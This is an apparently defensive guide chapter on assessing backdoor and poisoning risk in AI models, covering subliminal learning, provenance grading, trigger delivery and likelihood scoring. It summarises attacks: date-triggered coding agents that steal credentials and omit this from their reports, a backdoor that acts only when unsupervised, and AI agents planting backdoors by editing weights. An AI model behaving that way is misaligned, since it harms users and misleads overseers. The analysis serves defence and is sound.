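Developers increasingly train models on text that other models produced, so an assessor has to decide whether a model's lineage includes those other models. One reason to include them is that the small agents in *Malice in Agentland* learned to leak data by training on a stronger agent's records, though a careful reader could have found the leaks in those records. Subliminal learning is more troubling because a model can pick up another model's traits from text in which a reader would find no sign of them.

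Alex Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025. They instructed a "teacher" model to love owls, had it continue lists of numbers, and fine-tuned a "student" on the lists. The student came to prefer owls too, provided that it shared the teacher's base model. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested whether a backdoor could be passed on the same way. They trained teachers to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name, then trained students only on the teachers' number lists. The students answered in French on 23.5 per cent of prompts with a woman's name, compared with 95.5 per cent for the teachers, and on none of the other prompts.

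Dubiński and colleagues tested the effect under favourable conditions. They kept the half of the number lists most characteristic of the teacher, and they trained the students on the teacher's probabilities for each next number, which contain far more information than the numbers themselves. A student trained only on the numbers needed 4.5 million lists instead of 90,000, and its French rate peaked at 17 per cent before falling to 8.5 per cent. A developer who trains a model on a teacher's probabilities is therefore more exposed to the effect than one who buys a finished set of text.

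Researchers disagree about how robust subliminal learning is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) attribute the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small add-on and leaving the original weights unchanged. In their tests, the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also usually faded when the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) differed between training and testing. In one case, a student model mentioned wolves in 8.9 per cent of its answers before training. After training, it did so in 50.4 per cent with the training prompt and 12.9 per cent with no prompt.

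Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, then found the effect in a small model when they trained all its weights, so LoRA cannot be the whole explanation. They also found it between models with different starting weights, training data and architectures, though with number lists it was usually much weaker across models. Among students that clearly picked up the teacher's favourite animal, the median rise in that animal's probability was 35.3 percentage points when teacher and student were the same model, and 0.8 points when they differed in starting weights and training data order. When students learned from the teacher's probabilities instead, the preference passed between 26 of 30 pairs of different models.

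Other results are negative. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer between the OLMo and Qwen models in either direction. Dubiński and colleagues found none between two base models when the trait was skill at counting letters. A replication, *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026), confirmed the effect in general but found essentially none in the Ministral model. None of these studies showed a backdoor passing between different base models, since Tang and colleagues tested only preferences for animals, trees and colours.

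A teacher model can pass a hidden trait to a student model without writing any of its training data. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the student trained on its own answers, and a judge model only scored them. The judge's hidden trait still reached the student through the scores.

A lineage record should name every model that generated or graded training data, and the base model each was built from, which takes the developer a few lines. The evidence is too weak to justify rejecting a model only because its record omits a teacher. But a teacher that shares the student's base model should be scrutinised as closely as the base itself, especially if the student learned from the teacher's output probabilities.

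### What official guidance asks for

*AI Data Security* is the main US guidance on these records. The National Security Agency issued it in May 2025 with the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI, and partners in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It recommends that organisations hash their datasets, have each person sign the revisions they make, and keep a signed log that nobody can rewrite. If the data store fails its certificate check at the start of a training run, the organisation should abort the run and audit the data. The guidance also covers both of Carlini and colleagues' attacks, and it still describes Wikipedia's snapshots as happening at known times.

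These measures support integrity, origin and lineage. To show that inputs are trustworthy, the guidance relies mostly on certificates. Under it, buyers should "strongly consider" requiring suppliers to attest that their datasets and models are free from known compromised data. The word "known" makes this a weak assurance, because the honest developer who signed a poisoned model could truthfully provide the certificate. A better request, also in the guidance, is for developers to describe their filtering methods and give evidence that they work, because a buyer can examine that evidence.

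The guidance suggests adding clean data to "outnumber" a small number of poisoned samples. However, the 250-document study, published later that year, found that extra clean text did not protect against a crude payload.

The agencies have since extended their guidance beyond data. Digital Watch's *NSA warns of AI supply chain risks in new cybersecurity guidance* describes a further joint document that also covers models, software, infrastructure, hardware and outside services. The wider scope suits backdoors better, because a training-data log would not record a swapped chat template or a tampered compiler. Reese and colleagues also recommend provenance checks on models, but only alongside filtering and monitoring during use, because they consider it impractical for one organisation to vet all the outside data and models it relies on.

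### The developer's nationality

Some buyers instead ask only which country the developer is in. On 20 November 2026 the chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a report on American companies' growing use of Chinese open-weight models. They compare this growth with the spread of Huawei's network equipment, which Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace. They also warn that ordinary evaluations may miss differences in how the models behave.

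In an April letter to Airbnb, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the select committee pointed to a Chinese law that requires "technical support and assistance" to the security authorities on request. The core of their argument is sound, because a developer's staff can implant a backdoor, and so can a government that can compel them. The committees also cite a CrowdStrike study that links flaws in code written by the Chinese model DeepSeek to "political triggers". That pattern resembles a backdoor, but a model can acquire it by accident, so it does not establish that anyone planted it.

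The House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation into Security Risks* (2026) quotes a letter to the delivery company DoorDash in which the chairmen themselves accept that Chinese models can be capable, cheap and easy to customise, and can reduce dependence on a few suppliers. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), Airbnb runs its versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States, and the committees agree that such hosting substantially reduces the risk of sending user data directly to China. But it does not protect against a backdoor, because the model's weights are the same wherever the server is.

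A more serious objection is that a model's nationality is hard to determine. The chairmen observe that a company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into a product without disclosing where it came from. Townsend (2026), in *Think You've Eliminated Chinese AI?*, reports that Cisco researchers make the same point about country-of-origin labels. Chinese models can also depend on American ones. In a joint advisory in September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) stated that six Chinese companies had trained models on the outputs of American models. If a model's lineage includes the models whose outputs it was trained on, those Chinese models are partly American.

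A developer's nationality also has no bearing on most of the attacks described so far. An American developer's crawler can pick up a poisoned web page as easily as a Chinese developer's, and a malicious volunteer can repackage a model from either. Semgrep's statement that nobody has publicly shown deliberate poisoning in widely used open-source models applies to Chinese models too.

A developer's nationality is therefore a reason to raise the estimated likelihood of an attack by the state that can compel the developer, in deployments where that state would gain from a failure. This may be enough for a defence contractor to exclude a model, but it is a much weaker reason for a company that summarises calls about holiday rentals. Before either buyer signs a contract, the assessor should ask who could pressure anyone with write access, even if the developer is domestic. A ban on Chinese models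 depends on lineage records, because without them a buyer cannot tell which products contain one.

### A scale for grading provenance

The scale below grades the evidence for one artefact. Each grade assumes the evidence required by those above it in the table.

| Grade | Evidence | What an assessor may conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Origin unknown | A file name, an account name or a supplier's word | Nothing about who has handled the file |
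| 1. Integrity checked | The hash matches one obtained separately | This copy is the one that somebody published |
| 2. Origin verified | A valid signature from a key known to be the publisher's | Nobody without the key has changed the file since signing |
| 3. Lineage declared | The publisher lists the base model, data, code, and the models that generated or graded data | Where to look for trouble, and whether a problem found elsewhere affects this artefact |
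| 4. Lineage attested | Signed build records link each output to its inputs | The artefact came from the listed inputs, if the build system was sound |
| 5. Lineage independently verified | An outside party has repeated the process, or audited the inputs and the records | The listed process produced the artefact, and the inputs have whatever properties the outsider checked |

Grade 5 is achievable for some steps but nearly impossible for others. A second engineer can verify a quantised copy by converting the same official release with the same tool and comparing the results. Repeating a large pretraining run would cost about as much as the original and would rarely produce identical weights, so an auditor would have to examine the data, logs and access controls instead. The auditor could confirm which web crawl the developer used without knowing whether every page in it was trustworthy. Even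 grade 5 therefore supports a claim that the inputs are trustworthy only to the extent that someone has inspected them.

Each artefact is graded separately because a system rarely has just one artefact. An email assistant might combine signed weights at grade 2 with a chat template at grade 0 that an engineer copied from a forum. The template could carry the whole attack, so averaging the two grades would be misleading. The assessor should use the lowest grade among the artefacts that could produce the payload.

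A low provenance grade means the assessor cannot rule out anyone who might have handled the file, and must count all of them when estimating how likely an attack is. It is not evidence of a backdoor, and most anonymous uploads are probably harmless.

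## Who can set off the trigger, and what the system lets it do

Provenance records help an assessor judge whether somebody planted a backdoor, but not whether anybody could use it. A backdoor does harm only if its trigger reaches the deployed model and the system lets the payload take effect. Both conditions depend on the deployment, so the same poisoned file can be a serious danger in one company and almost harmless in another.

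### Why planting is only half of the attack

An attacker who has planted a backdoor normally can't use it without a way to present the trigger to the model (activation access). Suppose a contractor hides a backdoor in a model that inspects welds inside a locked factory, with a yellow sticker as the trigger. If nobody working for the contractor can get a sticker onto a part, the model goes on inspecting welds correctly. An assessor who looked only at the contractor would rate this backdoor the same as one the contractor had hidden in a road-sign camera, which anyone with a sticker could set off.

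Research papers also often cover only how the backdoor is planted. In *Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against LLMs Based on Natural Style Triggers*, Wei, Fan and colleagues (2026) criticise earlier work on language models for rarely explaining how text containing the trigger would get into a real system. Their example is an assistant that handles a company's incoming email and support tickets. The attacker publishes a backdoored model without knowing who will adopt it, and later writes to a company that uses it. Part of the message imitates the style of the Bible, and that style is the trigger. The model then inserts a link to the attacker's website in its summary or draft reply. An employee may send the draft on, or the company may save it as a template, so the link can reach people who never saw the original message.

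In tests on tasks that the attacker had not prepared for, the biblical style produced the link at least 97 per cent of the time. The link appeared in at most 2.5 per cent of answers to ordinary input. Setting off the trigger here takes one email. The company could accept messages only from known customers, but it cannot rule out a triggering email entirely without giving up the service.

### Who supplies the trigger

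| Who or what supplies it | Example | What the attacker needs after deployment |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker, directly | A file sent to a malware scanner, a phrase typed into a chatbot | Any way to submit input |
| Third-party content that the system reads | An email, a web page, the output of a tool | A way to write where the system reads |
| The physical scene | A sticker on a sign, a pair of glasses | Someone near the camera |
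| Ordinary users, by accident | A common phrase | Nothing |
| A date or situation that arrives unaided | The system clock reaching a chosen year | Nothing |

Third-party content is easy to overlook because the attacker isn't one of the system's users. For example, a company may let only its own staff talk to an agent but still let the agent read the whole web, where an attacker could place the trigger.

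A trigger can belong in more than one row. Abbasi and colleagues describe an attack on face recognition in which the trigger was an ordinary pair of eyeglass frames. An attacker can wear the frames, but so can a stranger who bought the same pair. *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (2026) mentions composite triggers, which require two particular objects to appear together, and this can also happen by chance. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026) describes a backdoor that needs both a phrase and a visual cue, so the attacker has to influence the robot's instructions as well as its surroundings.

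### Triggers that need no attacker

The last two rows contradict the claim, which NIST also makes, that every backdoor attacker needs both kinds of access. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2020) had already given a counterexample, a backdoor that made a model classify every review containing a certain name as positive. Reviewers write the name themselves, so the attacker doesn't need to change the input.

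Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov also point out that if such a trigger is common, the model cannot be accurate at both its real task and the backdoor, because the two require different answers to the same inputs. For example, a review model that went wrong whenever a popular actor was named would soon appear faulty.

An attacker can get round this limit by using a date as the trigger. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) trained agents that carry out software tasks by running commands. The agents behaved normally until the system date reached 2026, when they began uploading the user's credentials. The payload appeared on at least 99.6 per cent of triggered requests. The attacker in this threat model publishes the model and controls neither the user's prompts nor the computer it runs on. Every request from the start of 2026 carries the trigger, which would be absent from an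 evaluation run in 2025. The agents still did the requested work, so their accuracy barely fell.

An attacker therefore needs activation access unless the trigger will occur anyway. Without that access, the attacker has less control. Someone who publishes a model with a date trigger can choose when the backdoor fires but not whom it affects. They also need a way to profit when it fires. The stolen credentials have to reach the attacker's storage, so a company that blocks unknown outbound connections can stop this payload, even though it cannot prevent the trigger. But *Malice in Agentland* notes that an attacker who expects such a block could choose a payload that changes permissions, deletes data or emails secrets through an approved connection.

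Ordinary users can also set off a trigger. Reese and colleagues found that random words made precise triggers but looked odd in a text, while common phrases went unnoticed but also appeared in innocent requests. An attacker who wants one particular victim would probably choose random words. A common phrase, such as the "What is" in the malicious chat templates, suits an attacker who wants many victims.

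A scoring method can miss backdoors that fire without the attacker manipulating the model's inputs. *FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025) multiplies together scores for the conditions that an attack requires. For backdoors, these include how easily the attacker can manipulate the deployed model's inputs digitally and how easily they can do so physically. The publisher of the date-triggered agent can do neither, so both factors are zero and the risk score is zero, even though the backdoor fires on almost every request. An assessor should instead estimate the probability that the trigger reaches the model by any route, which is close to 1 for a date within the system's lifetime.

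### How much a trigger covers

Triggers also differ in scope, the range of inputs on which they work. Besides the global and class-conditional triggers described earlier, Reese and colleagues built location-conditional triggers that work only in a particular place, such as the bottom left of a road sign. To teach a model such conditions, they also trained it on correctly labelled inputs containing triggers that should have no effect.

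In a malware scanner, a global trigger would let any malicious file through, and whoever knew it could sell it to other criminals. A trigger tied to one family of malware would help only people who use that family. Requiring the trigger to be in a particular place reduces the harm less than it might seem, because someone using a sticker as the trigger can learn where to put it. The requirement may also keep the backdoor undiscovered for longer, since a stranger's sticker in the wrong place does nothing.

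Scope also affects how to read an attack success rate. Suppose a classifier has ten equally common classes, and the trigger always works on images from one class but only on those. A tester who pastes the trigger onto random images will measure a success rate of about 10 per cent, while an attacker who knows the right class and uses only images from it will succeed 100 per cent of the time.

With object detectors, which draw a labelled box around each thing they find, the harm depends on the payload and its reach. In one of the programme's pictures, a patch on a single zebra made the model miss that zebra but still find all the others. Other triggers sat in the background and affected every object of a class. If a car's detector had the first kind of backdoor, a pedestrian would have to carry the patch to go undetected, whereas with the second kind, one poster might hide every pedestrian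 in view.

Deleting a box is probably the worst payload for a car, because the car has no reason to brake. An added box can cause needless braking, which is dangerous on a motorway but obvious to the driver. A moved box could make the car misjudge a distance, and investigators might overlook the cause because the log would record that the car had detected the pedestrian. Relabelling matters only if the car treats the two classes differently. The ranking changes for a camera that guards a fence. Deletion lets an intruder in, but repeated false boxes may do the same by teaching the guards to ignore the alarm.

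### What the output controls

The impact of a backdoor depends largely on what the deployed system's output controls, who or what checks that output, how fast harm follows, whether anyone can undo it, and how many deployments share the artefact.

| | Malware classifier | Perception model in a car | Coding agent with shell access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output controls | Whether a file may run | Braking and steering | Any command the user's account can run |
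| Check | Other security software, if installed | Map, other sensors, the driver if there is time | The user at first, later often nobody |
| Speed of harm | Minutes to weeks | Seconds | Seconds |
| Can anyone undo it? | Staff can remove the malware but cannot recall stolen data | Not if someone is hurt | Backups restore files and new keys limit a leak, but copies of the data remain |
| Sharing | Every customer of the vendor | Every car with the same software | Everyone who downloaded the model |

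A backdoor in the malware classifier is the easiest for an attacker to trigger, because the attacker writes the file that the classifier examines. NIST notes that researchers have shown poisoning attacks on classifiers for malware, malicious PDFs and Android apps. But if the classifier misses a malicious file, a separate tool that watches what programs do may still catch it before it does damage. A backdoor in a car can kill within seconds, but if the trigger is a sticker, somebody has to visit each place where the attack should work.

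A coding agent is harder to contain because its shell (a program that accepts typed commands) lets the payload cause more than one kind of mistake. It is also harder to check than it appears. Pallakonda and colleagues observe that people review an agent's commands at first, then approve them automatically and read its summary instead. In their main test, with the model always choosing its most likely next word, none of the triggered agents' replies mentioned the upload. The original models, given the same upload in the conversation, mentioned it in over 90 per cent of replies. The malicious command also came with a legitimate one in 95 to 97 per cent of cases, so a tired reviewer might easily miss it.

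The agent's own account of its work therefore does not count as a check. A separate monitor that examines each command before it runs is much better. The version that Pallakonda and colleagues recommend caught every malicious command and wrongly flagged 1.73 per cent of legitimate ones. But all the malicious commands carried the same payload, so an assessor cannot assume the monitor would catch a different one.

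Of the three, the coding agent probably deserves attention first if it can reach valuable credentials. Removing its credentials and network connection would change that order, because the agent could then damage only the project it was working on, although its code might still introduce a flaw into a product.

Sharing components between deployments increases the harm from a backdoor and makes failures coincide. According to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), a single malicious entry in a shared plugin registry can reach every deployment that installs community plugins automatically. A date trigger fires everywhere at once, whereas a trigger the attacker has to deliver hits victims one at a time, so the first to notice can warn the rest. Even an assessor concerned with only one company should not count a second model built on the same base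 model as an independent check, because both may fail at the same moment.

### Why a low success rate may be enough

A payload that appears on only one triggered input in twenty may look like a failed attack. But the attacker can often try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

*P*(at least one) = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

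With *p* = 0.05 and *n* = 50, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95<sup>50</sup> ≈ 0.92. Fourteen attempts are enough for a better than even chance. At 1 per cent per attempt, 50 attempts still give about a 39 per cent chance. A support desk might receive 50 emails from one attacker without anyone noticing, and if ordinary users supply the trigger, 50 attempts could occur within a minute on a busy service.

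A backdoor with a low success rate is most dangerous when a single success does lasting damage, such as stealing a key or installing a program. An attacker who wants to skew a year of loan decisions needs more than one success, because the harm grows with the share of decisions affected. Reese and colleagues tested detectors separately on backdoors with low success rates.

This calculation depends heavily on the attempts being independent. A model set to give its most likely answer will normally respond to the same input in the same way, so fifty tries with that input amount to one attempt. All attempts against a model also share the effects of chance during its training, which can determine in advance how well the trigger works. Pallakonda and colleagues trained four models on the same mix of data, changing only the random seed, and their attack success rates ranged from 23 to 99.7 per cent.

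The effect can be large. Suppose half of the models trained in a certain way have a success rate of 10 per cent and the other half have no working backdoor. The average is still 5 per cent, but the chance of success within 50 attempts on one model is

0.5 × (1 − 0.9<sup>50</sup>) ≈ 0.50,

and further attempts would hardly raise it.

Attempts against an agent are also linked because the agent carries information from one step to the next. *BackdoorAgent* (2026) tracked triggers through agents built on a GPT model. The trigger persisted in 78 per cent of attacks through the agent's memory, 60 per cent of those through its tools and 44 per cent of those through its planning. Fifty steps after one poisoned web page may be closer to one attempt than to fifty, so an assessor should count separate sessions rather than steps.

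Defenders can break the chain too. If they notice a fraction *q* of failed attempts and shut the attacker out each time, the chance of ever succeeding is

*p* / (1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)).

With *p* = 0.05 and *q* = 0.10, this comes to about 34 per cent, however long the attacker keeps trying. Whether defenders can notice a failed attempt depends on what the failure looks like. If a malware scanner catches a triggered file, the defender sees a piece of malware, but an email assistant that ignores a biblical turn of phrase gives no sign that anyone tried to trigger it.

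### DeepSeek and politically sensitive words

The DeepSeek study that the House committees cited is the hardest case for these distinctions. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports tests of the open-weight model DeepSeek-R1 on 50 coding tasks. The researchers varied one phrase in the system prompt that described whom the code was for but had no bearing on the tasks. Without such a phrase, 19 per cent of the answers contained vulnerable code. When the prompt mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet, 27.2 per cent had severe vulnerabilities.

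That is a relative rise of about 43 per cent, which CrowdStrike rounds up to "almost 50%". The researchers tried 121 combinations of phrases, so chance may have inflated the Tibet figure, which represents about 68 vulnerable answers out of the 250 collected for each combination. The general pattern has broader support, because mentions of Falun Gong, the Uyghurs or Tibet led to significantly less secure code. The researchers used another language model to judge the code, and it identified vulnerable code with 91 per cent accuracy on 85 answers that a person had also scored.

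In a follow-up, the researchers asked for a complete website for a Uyghur community. The model built one with a working sign-up form and an administrator's page that anyone could open. The website had severe flaws every time they repeated the request. Websites for a football fan club also had flaws, but much milder ones.

This behaviour has something like a trigger and a payload, but the trigger only makes flawed code more common on average, and the model often writes flawed code without it. CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. It suggests that training the model to follow the Chinese government's political line may have taught it to associate these groups with bad things in general, and that this association affected its code. CrowdStrike says it cannot establish the cause. Without evidence of intent, "natural backdoor" is the closest term,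 though it fits loosely because the effect is so weak.

### Whether intent matters to risk

A customer's data leaks through a flaw just as easily whether the flaw came from malice or from a side effect of training. The OECD's *DeepSeek AI Generates Flawed Code for Disfavored Groups* (2025), an entry in its monitor of AI incidents, takes this view of an earlier CrowdStrike experiment. It classes the result as an incident because insecure code could lead to injury or disruption, without finding that anyone meant it to. (The harm it describes is still hypothetical.)

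Intent affects how likely someone is to exploit the flaw. A person who planted a backdoor knows the trigger, can plant the same flaw every time, and may be waiting to use it. In the DeepSeek case the flaws varied, so an intruder would have to search each program for them. CrowdStrike's report narrows this gap, because anyone who reads it knows whose software to search first. An assessor who cannot establish intent can estimate the risk with and without it, and in many deployments both estimates will lead to the same choice of control.

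For a software team in Tibet, the ordinary error rate matters more than the political effect. If answers are independent, ten requests have about an 88 per cent chance of producing at least one vulnerable answer at the normal rate, and about a 96 per cent chance at the higher rate. The team needs to review the code in either case. It can also leave its location out of the system prompt. This has no drawback and removes the phrase that CrowdStrike tested, though the same words may still reach the model through the team's files.

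## How to estimate likelihood and score the risk

An assessor has to estimate the likelihood of a backdoor attack by combining a few known cases with published experiments and facts about the deployment. Nobody has records of these attacks comparable to the millions of past claims that a motor insurer can use to estimate the chance of a crash.

### What searches of public models have found

Reese and colleagues ran TrojAI's detectors on models from public repositories and, by January 2026, had found no coordinated attack on a widely deployed system. They warned that this did not guarantee safety. Detectors that worked on one kind of model often failed on another, and the team considers backdoors in large language models an unsolved problem. Their search is therefore weaker evidence about language models than about image classifiers.

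Later reports add real cases, but only of backdoors in the chat template. Malspark's scan in November found five malicious GGUF models, three of which had a hidden trigger there. The reports contain no real attack that used a backdoor in the weights.

The Malspark scan also allows a rough calculation of frequency. Faisal (2026), in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*, puts the number of GGUF repositories it covered at 226,310, which gives

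5 / 226,310 ≈ 2.2 per 100,000.

Counting only the three models with a hidden trigger, the rate is 1.3 per 100,000. (The earlier figure of one in 36,000 used April's smaller count of repositories.)

### From a count of files to a likelihood

Malspark's rate covers only what the scanner can detect, and would be the same if thousands of the other models had backdoors in their weights. The rate also depends on what counts as malicious. *Canary*, another audit of GGUF templates, found 24 malicious ones in 185,000 models, or about 13 per 100,000, which is nearly six times Malspark's rate. *Canary* looks for any template that covertly changes what a model writes, which may be a broader test, and the two scans may also have covered different models.

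A scan on a single day also misses models that were uploaded and removed earlier. Faisal dates the two Mir2k uploads to 22 and 24 November, and KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) reports that Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 29 November. If malicious models typically stay online for a week, finding five on one day suggests about 260 uploads a year. This figure is very rough because all five came from two accounts, but it shows why the number online on a given day is a poor measure of how often attackers try.

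Repositories also differ in how many users they have. By ThreatRoundup's count, one of the five models accounted for 1,488 of the 2,428 downloads. In May 2026, HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* (2026) described a fake copy of an OpenAI release, which had more than 200,000 downloads, over eighty times the total for Malspark's five models. It contained ordinary malware rather than a backdoor, but a backdoored model could become popular in the same way. An assessor would prefer to know the share of downloads that are malicious, which can't be calculated from a count of repositories.

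The rate also depends on which models an organisation downloads. All five models were offered as "uncensored". Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that the site hosted more than 6,500 models with that or a similar tag in July. Five in 6,500 is about 77 per 100,000, or 35 times the rate for GGUF models in general. The comparison is loose because the tagged models include other formats and the counts come from different months. A company that downloads only official releases would have avoided all five. Other sites also need checking. On 29 November, KIberblick found that an exact copy of one of the malicious files, with 173 downloads, was still available on Ollama, a service for running models locally.

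### Are attacks rare, or do they go unseen?

Backdoor attacks may be rare. Criminals can steal passwords with ordinary malware, as the fake OpenAI release did, so they have little need for a hidden trigger. An attacker who plants a backdoor also has to wait for a victim to adopt the model.

But successful attacks may also go unseen, because a victim could mistake the payload for one of the model's ordinary errors. Splunk's *Trust at Inference Time*, an investigation of GGUF templates, notes that most practitioners can see little of the input their models receive at runtime. The known cases were also crude, with a trigger as common as "What is", so searches may be catching only careless attackers.

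Whether few reports mean few attacks depends on whom the attacker wants to harm. An attack on thousands of strangers leaves many infected machines, and sooner or later one of the owners investigates, so the shortage of reports is reasonable evidence that mass attacks are uncommon. An attack on one bank may leave a single incident, which the bank may misread or keep secret, so we would expect few reports whether or not such attacks happen. The observed rate is therefore a fair guide to likelihood for a small firm that nobody would single out, but nearly useless for a defence ministry.

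It may also go out of date quickly. Düzgün notes that Pillar Security demonstrated hidden instructions in GGUF templates in July 2025. Sixteen months later, Malspark found attackers using them. Attackers could also start using weight editing, which is becoming easier. *AI Agents Plant Hidden Backdoors in Vision Models by Editing Weights Directly* (Faisal, 2026) describes an experiment in which two of Anthropic's models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2, planted backdoors in five open-weight models that read both images and text. Each backdoor cost less than $30, and the attack success rate reached 100 per cent. Anyone assessing a system that will run for three years should not assume that this year's frequency will last.

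### A chain of conditional probabilities

Since the known cases cannot give a likelihood for a particular system, the assessor can break the attack into steps and estimate each one:

*P*(harm) = *P*(access) × *P*(implantation | access) × *P*(survival | implantation) × *P*(delivery | survival) × *P*(damage | delivery).

The vertical bar means "given", and each term assumes that all the earlier steps have succeeded. "Access" means that somebody who wants to plant a backdoor gains the ability to do so within a year. The definition includes intent because the term would otherwise count every engineer with write permission, and hardly any of them would try to plant one.

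Suppose a company runs a coding agent on a model it downloaded. With illustrative figures, the chain gives

0.05 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.6 ≈ 0.011,

or about a 1.1 per cent chance of harm in a year.

| Step | Figure | Where it could come from |
|---|---|---|
| Access | 0.05 | Lists of who can change each artefact, past intrusions at the company and its suppliers, provenance grades, scans of repositories |
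| Implantation | 0.8 | Published experiments with a similar model, payload and kind of access |
| Survival through training and checks | 0.9 | Experiments on retraining, or a trial in the company's own pipeline |
| Delivery of the trigger | 0.5 | Records of whose text and files reach the model |
| Damage | 0.6 | The attack success rate, the agent's permissions, tests of monitoring |

The likelihood that an attacker gains access is the hardest figure to defend because no laboratory experiment measures it. Pogorelec's article on Microsoft's neuron-editing technique mentions a compromised account, development pipeline or storage system as possible ways to reach the weights. A company can at least count how many such accounts, pipelines and storage systems it has and how often intruders have got into similar ones.

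Implantation has the most published evidence, but that evidence has to match the attacker's position. An attacker who can edit the weights will usually succeed. For a dishonest data supplier, like the one in the shop-agent experiment, the likelihood of success depends on how many records the company accepts from one source.

A backdoor's survival varies with its payload. Reese and colleagues note that in the four-payload experiment described earlier, a simple attack that disrupted the model's output lasted through later training with only 0.001 per cent of the pretraining data poisoned. The company can also run its own survival test. Its engineers could plant a harmless backdoor in a test copy, such as one that adds a nonsense word to its answers, and send that copy through the normal steps of fine-tuning, compression and approval. If the word still appears at the end, the pipeline would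 probably let a similar malicious backdoor through. The engineers could also replace the nonsense word with a harmless command to test whether monitoring stops the payload, which would help them estimate the damage figure.

The condition in each term is easy to forget. Suppose half of the likely attackers are insiders, whose backdoors always survive the checks and who can deliver the trigger 90 per cent of the time. The other half are strangers, with figures of 20 and 10 per cent. Average survival is 0.6 and average delivery is 0.5, so multiplying the averages gives 0.30. The true figure is

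(1.0 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1) / 2 = 0.46,

because most of the backdoors that survive belong to insiders, and insiders can usually deliver the trigger. It is safer to work through the chain once for each kind of attacker and combine the results.

An attacker can create such a link deliberately. Reese and colleagues describe AdaptiveBackdoor, a demonstration in which an agent acts maliciously only after inferring that nobody is supervising it. If staff review half of the agent's commands, halving the damage figure would be a mistake, because this backdoor's payload would appear only in the half that nobody reviews.

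### How FRAME turns answers into a score

The FRAME scoring method automates a similar calculation for a long list of attacks on machine learning. Shapira and colleagues designed it in 2025 for owners who know their own system but not the research on attacks.

The system's owner chooses one attacker, such as a customer or an employee, and fills in a questionnaire. It covers what the system does, how far it meets the conditions that attacks need, and how serious different failures would be. A language model rewords the questions to suit the system. The answers about conditions and seriousness become numbers between 0 and 1.

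For each attack *a*, FRAME multiplies the scores of the conditions that the attack needs:

*F*(*a*) = *f*<sub>1</sub> × *f*<sub>2</sub> × … × *f*<sub>*n*</sub>.

FRAME calculates *F* separately for digital and physical attacks, then puts it on a logarithmic scale:

*N*(*a*) = (log(*F*(*a*) + *ε*) − min) / (max − min).

Here *ε* is a small number used to avoid taking the logarithm of zero, and min and max are the lowest and highest logarithms among the listed attacks. The most feasible attack therefore gets 1 and the least feasible gets 0.

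The success rate, *SR*, comes from a database of published attacks. If none matches the system exactly, FRAME relaxes the criteria step by step and gives closer matches more weight. It multiplies *N* by *SR* to get a likelihood for each mode of attack, and combines the two modes:

*L*(*a*) = 1 − (1 − *L*<sub>digital</sub>)(1 − *L*<sub>physical</sub>).

The final score is 10 × *L*(*a*) × *I*(*a*), where *I* is the impact, with a maximum of 10.

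For example, suppose an email malware scanner has a backdoor that an attacker can only trigger digitally. If *F* is 0.18 on a list that runs from 0.001 to 0.9, then *N* ≈ 0.76, ignoring *ε*. With a published success rate of 0.9, *L* is about 0.69. If the owner rates the seriousness of a missed file at 0.8 and the impact is also 0.8, the score is about 5.5.

The impact formula printed in the August 2025 text would give a different answer. It is

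*I*(*a*) = (1 − *s*<sub>1</sub>) × (1 − *s*<sub>2</sub>) × …,

where each *s* is the seriousness of one kind of failure. Shapira and colleagues write that impact rises with the number and severity of the failures, but this formula makes it fall. A seriousness of 0.8 gives an impact of 0.2, and the scanner's score drops to 1.4. They probably meant 1 minus that product. Their published results suggest that the software does something of the kind, since the attacks that one system's owners feared most also came out on top. Anyone who rebuilds FRAME in a spreadsheet should look for a corrected version of the paper, and otherwise make this change.

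### What a FRAME score can support

Shapira and colleagues tested FRAME on six working systems, including a malware classifier for email and a model that ranks product reviews. The people who built or studied each system consistently agreed that the five top-ranked attacks were its greatest risks. Three experts rated FRAME's overall accuracy at 9 out of 10 on average. This is decent evidence that informed people find the rankings sensible. But both groups saw FRAME's answers before giving their own, which may have influenced them, and nobody compared FRAME's scores with how often attacks happen.

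Multiplying the answers assumes that each condition is a separate obstacle. If two answers are low because of the same vigilant reviewer, FRAME counts that reviewer twice. Two answers of 0.3 become 0.09, even though the attacker has to get past only one person.

The success rates are probably higher than real attackers would achieve, because researchers tend to publish attacks that work and usually give themselves access that a real attacker would have to obtain. The database also contains errors. A language model extracted its records from papers, and a manual check of 50 of them found an average accuracy of 0.8.

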